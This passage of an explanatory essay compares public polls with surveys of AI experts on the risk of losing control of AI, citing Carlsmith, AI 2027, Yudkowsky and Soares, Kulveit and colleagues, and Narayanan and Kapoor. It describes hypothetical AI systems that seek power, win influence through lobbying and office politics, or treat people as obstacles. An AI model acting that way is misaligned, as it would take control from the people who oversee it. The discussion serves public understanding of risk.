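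Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. More importantly, chimpanzees had no part in shaping human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI and what to connect it to. Someone who assumes that smarter AI will be in charge therefore skips the third and fourth steps, where researchers disagree most. Yahoo/YouGov's wording makes this easy to do because it combines the two claims.

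Distrust of technology companies can also lead people to accept some of Carlsmith's steps without considering whether an AI could have goals of its own. Someone who thinks companies will release anything profitable has a good reason to accept the second step. She also has part of the case for the fourth, since Carlsmith expects the least responsible developers to use risky systems first and put pressure on the others to follow. But she may expect a world in which AI obeys a handful of executives perfectly. Carlsmith explicitly leaves such cases out of his estimate because no AI system is seeking power in them.

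Her distrust fits *AI 2027* better, since the government in that scenario worries about misalignment, the power of a private company and job losses. People who distrust companies would also expect a mistake like the committee's decision to continue. The developers' motives matter less in the sudden scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares think even careful, well-meaning developers would fail if they used anything like today's methods.

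Some people expect a conscious or hostile machine, as in "Terminator", but the researchers' scenarios require neither consciousness nor hostility. MIRI argues that an AI pursuing a goal would treat people in its way like any other obstacle. Someone watching for signs of hatred might be reassured by months with a friendly chatbot. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be, because training a system to sound friendly doesn't show what it would do with more power.

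In the surveys described above, pollsters did not ask people why they expect a loss of control, so nobody can say how many have each reason in mind. Pollsters could easily ask those who answered "likely" whether it would happen because AI had goals nobody intended, because companies were careless, because people had come to depend on AI, or simply because AI would be smarter.

### Why the gradual scenario fits many public worries better

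When Americans describe AI's dangers in their own words, they mention dependence, weaker human abilities and lost jobs more often than a machine rebellion. Those three concerns are part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require any of them. Large majorities are also uneasy about declining human oversight and the power of technology companies. In focus groups held for the Foundation for American Innovation, young people worried that AI was shifting power from workers to employers, which closely resembles a central step in the gradual scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

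The resemblance is only partial. Many people fear that they will become lazy or forget how to think, but Kulveit and colleagues worry more that people will no longer be needed. An accountant who stayed sharp and never used a chatbot could still lose her influence if companies and governments no longer needed accountants. Education or self-discipline might protect her from the danger that most respondents describe, but would do little to preserve her influence.

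In the milder version of the gradual scenario, people receive a generous government payment but still lose their say over the future, because the institutions they depend on no longer need them. People who fear for their jobs may see unemployment mainly as a loss of income, a problem the payment would solve. The polls don't show how many Americans connect work with political power.

AP-NORC found that similar shares of adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. In the sudden scenario, these aims are unrelated, since a country could protect every job and still lose control. Kulveit and colleagues connect them, arguing that the economy's need for people is one of the main reasons humans have kept control so far.

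Polls show that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide alone on matters such as loans or parole. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push businesses to hand over decisions even if the public objects, so this resistance may not prevent the gradual scenario. Americans' views would matter mainly if they led to laws that bound every competitor, and such laws might not cover foreign companies.

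The standard question about control could miscount people who expect the gradual scenario. Suppose a man believes that every AI system will obey its owner, but that ordinary people will still end up with no influence over anything. If a pollster asked him whether AI would become too advanced for humans to control, he could reasonably say "unlikely". The pollster would then count him as an optimist, although he expects what Kulveit and colleagues consider an existential catastrophe.

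### The case that people can control more capable AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument that greater capability leads to loss of control. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and a guide published that September, they argue that AI does good or harm when people put it to use. Many steps separate an advance in the laboratory from an effect on society, they say, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

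Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A program that doubled its skill at medicine would still need a hospital to let it prescribe drugs. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think people can control AI by restricting what it can do, without first solving alignment, or making sure it has the right goals. A bank could let AI prepare payments, for example, but require an employee to release them. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this kind of control is particularly hard or needs scientific breakthroughs.

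They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests, two of the tasks that would matter most in a takeover. If they are right, a takeover would be harder at the first and fifth of Carlsmith's steps.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they forecast nearly as well as is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misses their point, because they count people's tools as part of human ability, so better AI would also make human forecasters better. But the race scenario doesn't depend much on who is right about persuasion. Its AI wins influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its writers think the story would still work if the AI were only as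 good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It also disputes the claim that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim looks less secure now, since Amodei reported in mid-2026 that AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. But writing code is only part of research, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument doesn't depend on this claim.

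The strongest challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is that external limits last only as long as people maintain them. A bank that requires an employee to approve every payment will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and a general who insists on approving each decision may fear an enemy who has stopped doing so. Carlsmith, Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Kulveit and colleagues all rely on this kind of competitive pressure in their arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the limits will last without effort. They call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and want governments to prepare for harm they can't foresee. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether institutions will keep restrictions that cost them money or weaken them militarily, and progress in AI alone won't settle that.

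A person can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about control and still expect very capable AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 64% thought AI would probably be able to do any intellectual task a human can, while 37% thought a loss of control was unlikely. The share of adults who hold both views could be from 1% to 37%.

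## Do AI experts expect the same things as the public?

AI experts are far more optimistic than the American public about what AI will do for the country. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 41% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something close to it. Pollsters have mostly asked experts and the public different questions, so it is hard to tell how much the two groups disagree about these dangers.

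### Who counts as an expert?

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from around the world who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). These researchers know how AI systems work, but they were not chosen for their skill at forecasting.

For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) defined AI experts more broadly. Between August and October 2024, they surveyed 1,013 U.S.-based people who had written papers for or spoken at any of 21 AI conferences, including some on business, policy or ethics. Pew also put many of the same questions to 5,410 adults from its probability-based panel. It didn't weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on who works in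 AI, so the expert percentages describe only the people who replied.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a panel with another group of experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. Many of the public panelists were especially engaged participants in previous research, so they may follow AI more closely than most people.

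### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked AI experts when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter standard than human-level AI. Assuming science continued without major disruption, the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast had been a 50% chance by 2060.

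Other researchers in the same survey were asked about every occupation instead of every task, and their 50% date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. The form of the question also mattered, as researchers who named a year for each probability reached 50% after 17 years, while those who gave a probability for each year reached it after 34. Experts' answers can evidently depend on wording as much as the public's do.

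On extinction, each researcher saw one of three questions, chosen at random.

| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. All three questions covered human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so none of the figures is an estimate for extinction alone.

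Researchers asked about AI ruining humanity through a loss of human control (last row) gave higher answers than those asked about AI ruining humanity in any way (first row). This is puzzling because losing control is only one of the ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Mentioning a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. If that happens to people who publish AI research, it could easily happen to poll respondents who read that AI will become too advanced to control.

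The 10% is also not a forecast of loss of control itself, which humanity could survive.

The researchers did consider some premises that pollsters leave out. After reading an argument that advanced AI would do what people ask for instead of what they want, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. They also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median researcher gave every trait at least an even chance except "take actions to attain power."

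Grace and colleagues did this survey before three years of rapid progress in AI. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that the group had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

### What a newer panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

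Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving at all.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts may already be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. Each group's median answer was between three and four hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

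### Where experts and the public differ

Pew's paired surveys give the clearest comparison because AI experts and the public answered the same questions at about the same time. The predictions in the table are for the next 20 years.

| Pew question, 2024 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
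| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

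Experts and the public differ most about work. They nearly agree about false information and the trustworthiness of companies, and majorities of both worry that the government will regulate AI too little.

Experts and the public are also about equally likely to want more control over AI in their own lives, though that has little to do with machines escaping human control. Pew Research Center found that 38% of experts were comfortable with the control they had, compared with 19% of the public. The shares who wanted more control were still similar because 26% of the public were unsure, compared with 4% of experts.

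Pew Research Center also asked whether today's AI would do certain jobs better than the people who do them for a living. For driving, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said it would. But Pew reported no results on whether AI would become more intelligent than people overall or escape their control. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, a chapter of the same report, has the closest results. In it, 40% of adults thought AI was likely to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. More of the public also expected AI to cause major harm to humans (35%, compared with 20% of experts). The gap was wider in the share who considered major harm unlikely (46% of experts and 18% of the public). "Major harm" could include harm from criminals using AI as well as from AI acting on its own.

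The phrase "thinking on its own" is just as vague. Some people may have taken it to mean consciousness, but another survey suggests that experts and the public have similar expectations about that. Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers the same questions about subjective experience as they asked the public. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that some AI system would have subjective experience by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100, close to the public's 30% and 60%. When all the forecasts were combined, the researchers and the public did not differ significantly on timing. The two groups in Pew's surveys may therefore have disagreed about something else, such as whether AI will act without instructions.

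The public and researchers made similar forecasts but differed on policy. In the same study, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with only 17% of researchers.

### Why a researcher's 5% can't be set beside "somewhat likely"

The researchers' 5% is a median probability, while Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is the share of adults who thought AI would probably destroy humanity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

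Converting verbal answers into percentages doesn't make them comparable with numerical estimates, because people use the same words for different probabilities. Grace and colleagues used "unlikely" for chances between 10% and 40%. Kestin and Soares used it for 5% to 20% and described 20% to 40% as "possible but unlikely". Someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster may well choose "somewhat likely" in a public poll, while a researcher with the same belief would answer "30" in a survey that asks for a percentage.

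These estimates may not be very reliable. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this explains the researchers' 5%, since someone who meant one in a million and wanted a whole number would have typed 0 or 1. That seems right, but the researchers might still have given a different answer if they had seen those odds first.

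The two surveys can still be compared roughly. The researchers' median answer to the first extinction question was 5%, and the middle half of their answers covered 19 points, so the top of that range was at most 24%. At least three quarters of the researchers therefore put the chance at 24% or less. More of the public than of the researchers expected disaster, unless many of the 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll used "likely" for chances below about one in four. The researchers' question also included disempowerment, which should have raised their answers.

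But that conclusion depends on which poll of the public you use. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years. If "moderately likely" means about a 20% chance, the public and the researchers were about equally worried that year.

### What the surveys can tell us

The difference in general optimism is real, because experts and the public answered the same question and the gap was very large, but its size is less certain. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive one, almost the same as Pew's 56%. But 42% of its public panel did too, compared with 17% of Pew's. National opinion had not become that much more positive, so the higher public figure probably reflects who joins a forecasting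 panel, and perhaps the answer options, since a third of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative".

AI experts and the public rank the dangers of AI in much the same way. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Next came dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control people (both 73%). In Clearer Thinking's ranking, members of the public also put misinformation, manipulation and authoritarian control at the top. The leading dangers on both lists came from people misusing AI. The main exception is job loss, which worries the public much more.

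Neither the public nor experts consistently expect AI milestones sooner. In GovAI's 2018 survey, the public expected high-level machine intelligence to arrive decades earlier than AI researchers did, while Dreksler and colleagues found that the two groups gave similar dates for AI with subjective experience. In the 2026 panel, the public expected slower progress than experts did. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Perhaps people give earlier dates for an impressive idea with no clear test than for a specific achievement. The three surveys also took place years apart, so the order may have changed as experts revised their views.

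The public panel was less hopeful about AI than the experts, even though it expected AI to matter less. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8, the public panel's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for the experts.

### Is the public misinformed, or are experts too optimistic?

In a 2023 survey, about 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, to a large extent or almost entirely. This is only the researchers' opinion, and the question didn't specify which people or which concerns.

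More direct evidence of a gap in knowledge comes from 2024, when 98% of the experts Pew surveyed had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults. Most experts (79%) thought Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of adults thought they did so themselves. The public may also miss some of the risks that experts see. Only 33% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts. That difference is hard to explain if the public is just more fearful about everything.

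Knowing more doesn't seem to make experts less worried about catastrophe. According to AI Impacts, researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities of extinction than those who had thought less. Worry may have led them to think about the subject. And training AI models doesn't teach anyone to answer some of the relevant questions, such as whether governments will restrain companies in a race.

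The opposite explanation is that optimists are more likely to become AI experts. Someone who expects AI to be a disaster has good reason to choose another career, and Kestin and Soares note that this could lower researchers' estimates of the danger. Experts also have money and reputations at stake. In Pew's survey, 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities.

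Working for a private company can't explain most of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Among university experts, 55% expected AI to be good for the country, more than three times the public's share and not far below the 63% among experts at private companies. Academics also chose to work on AI, however, so career selection could still have affected both groups' views.

Most of the experts were men, but that explains little of the gap between their optimism and the public's. McClain and colleagues report that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still far above the public's 17%.

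Some critics think the 2023 survey was biased the other way, towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried people could have been overrepresented. Grace, defending her own survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk. Her better evidence is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given the social effects of such machines little or no thought. These researchers had no obvious reason to take part out of fear.

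Experts and the public could also agree about what AI will do but disagree about whether it is good, because they stand to gain or lose different things. A machine-learning engineer might look forward to the same automation that worries a cashier.

Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also think it could cause a catastrophe. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of researchers thought machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They make up about a third of all the researchers (0.683 × 0.484), and most of them would probably say in a survey like Pew's that AI will be good for the country.
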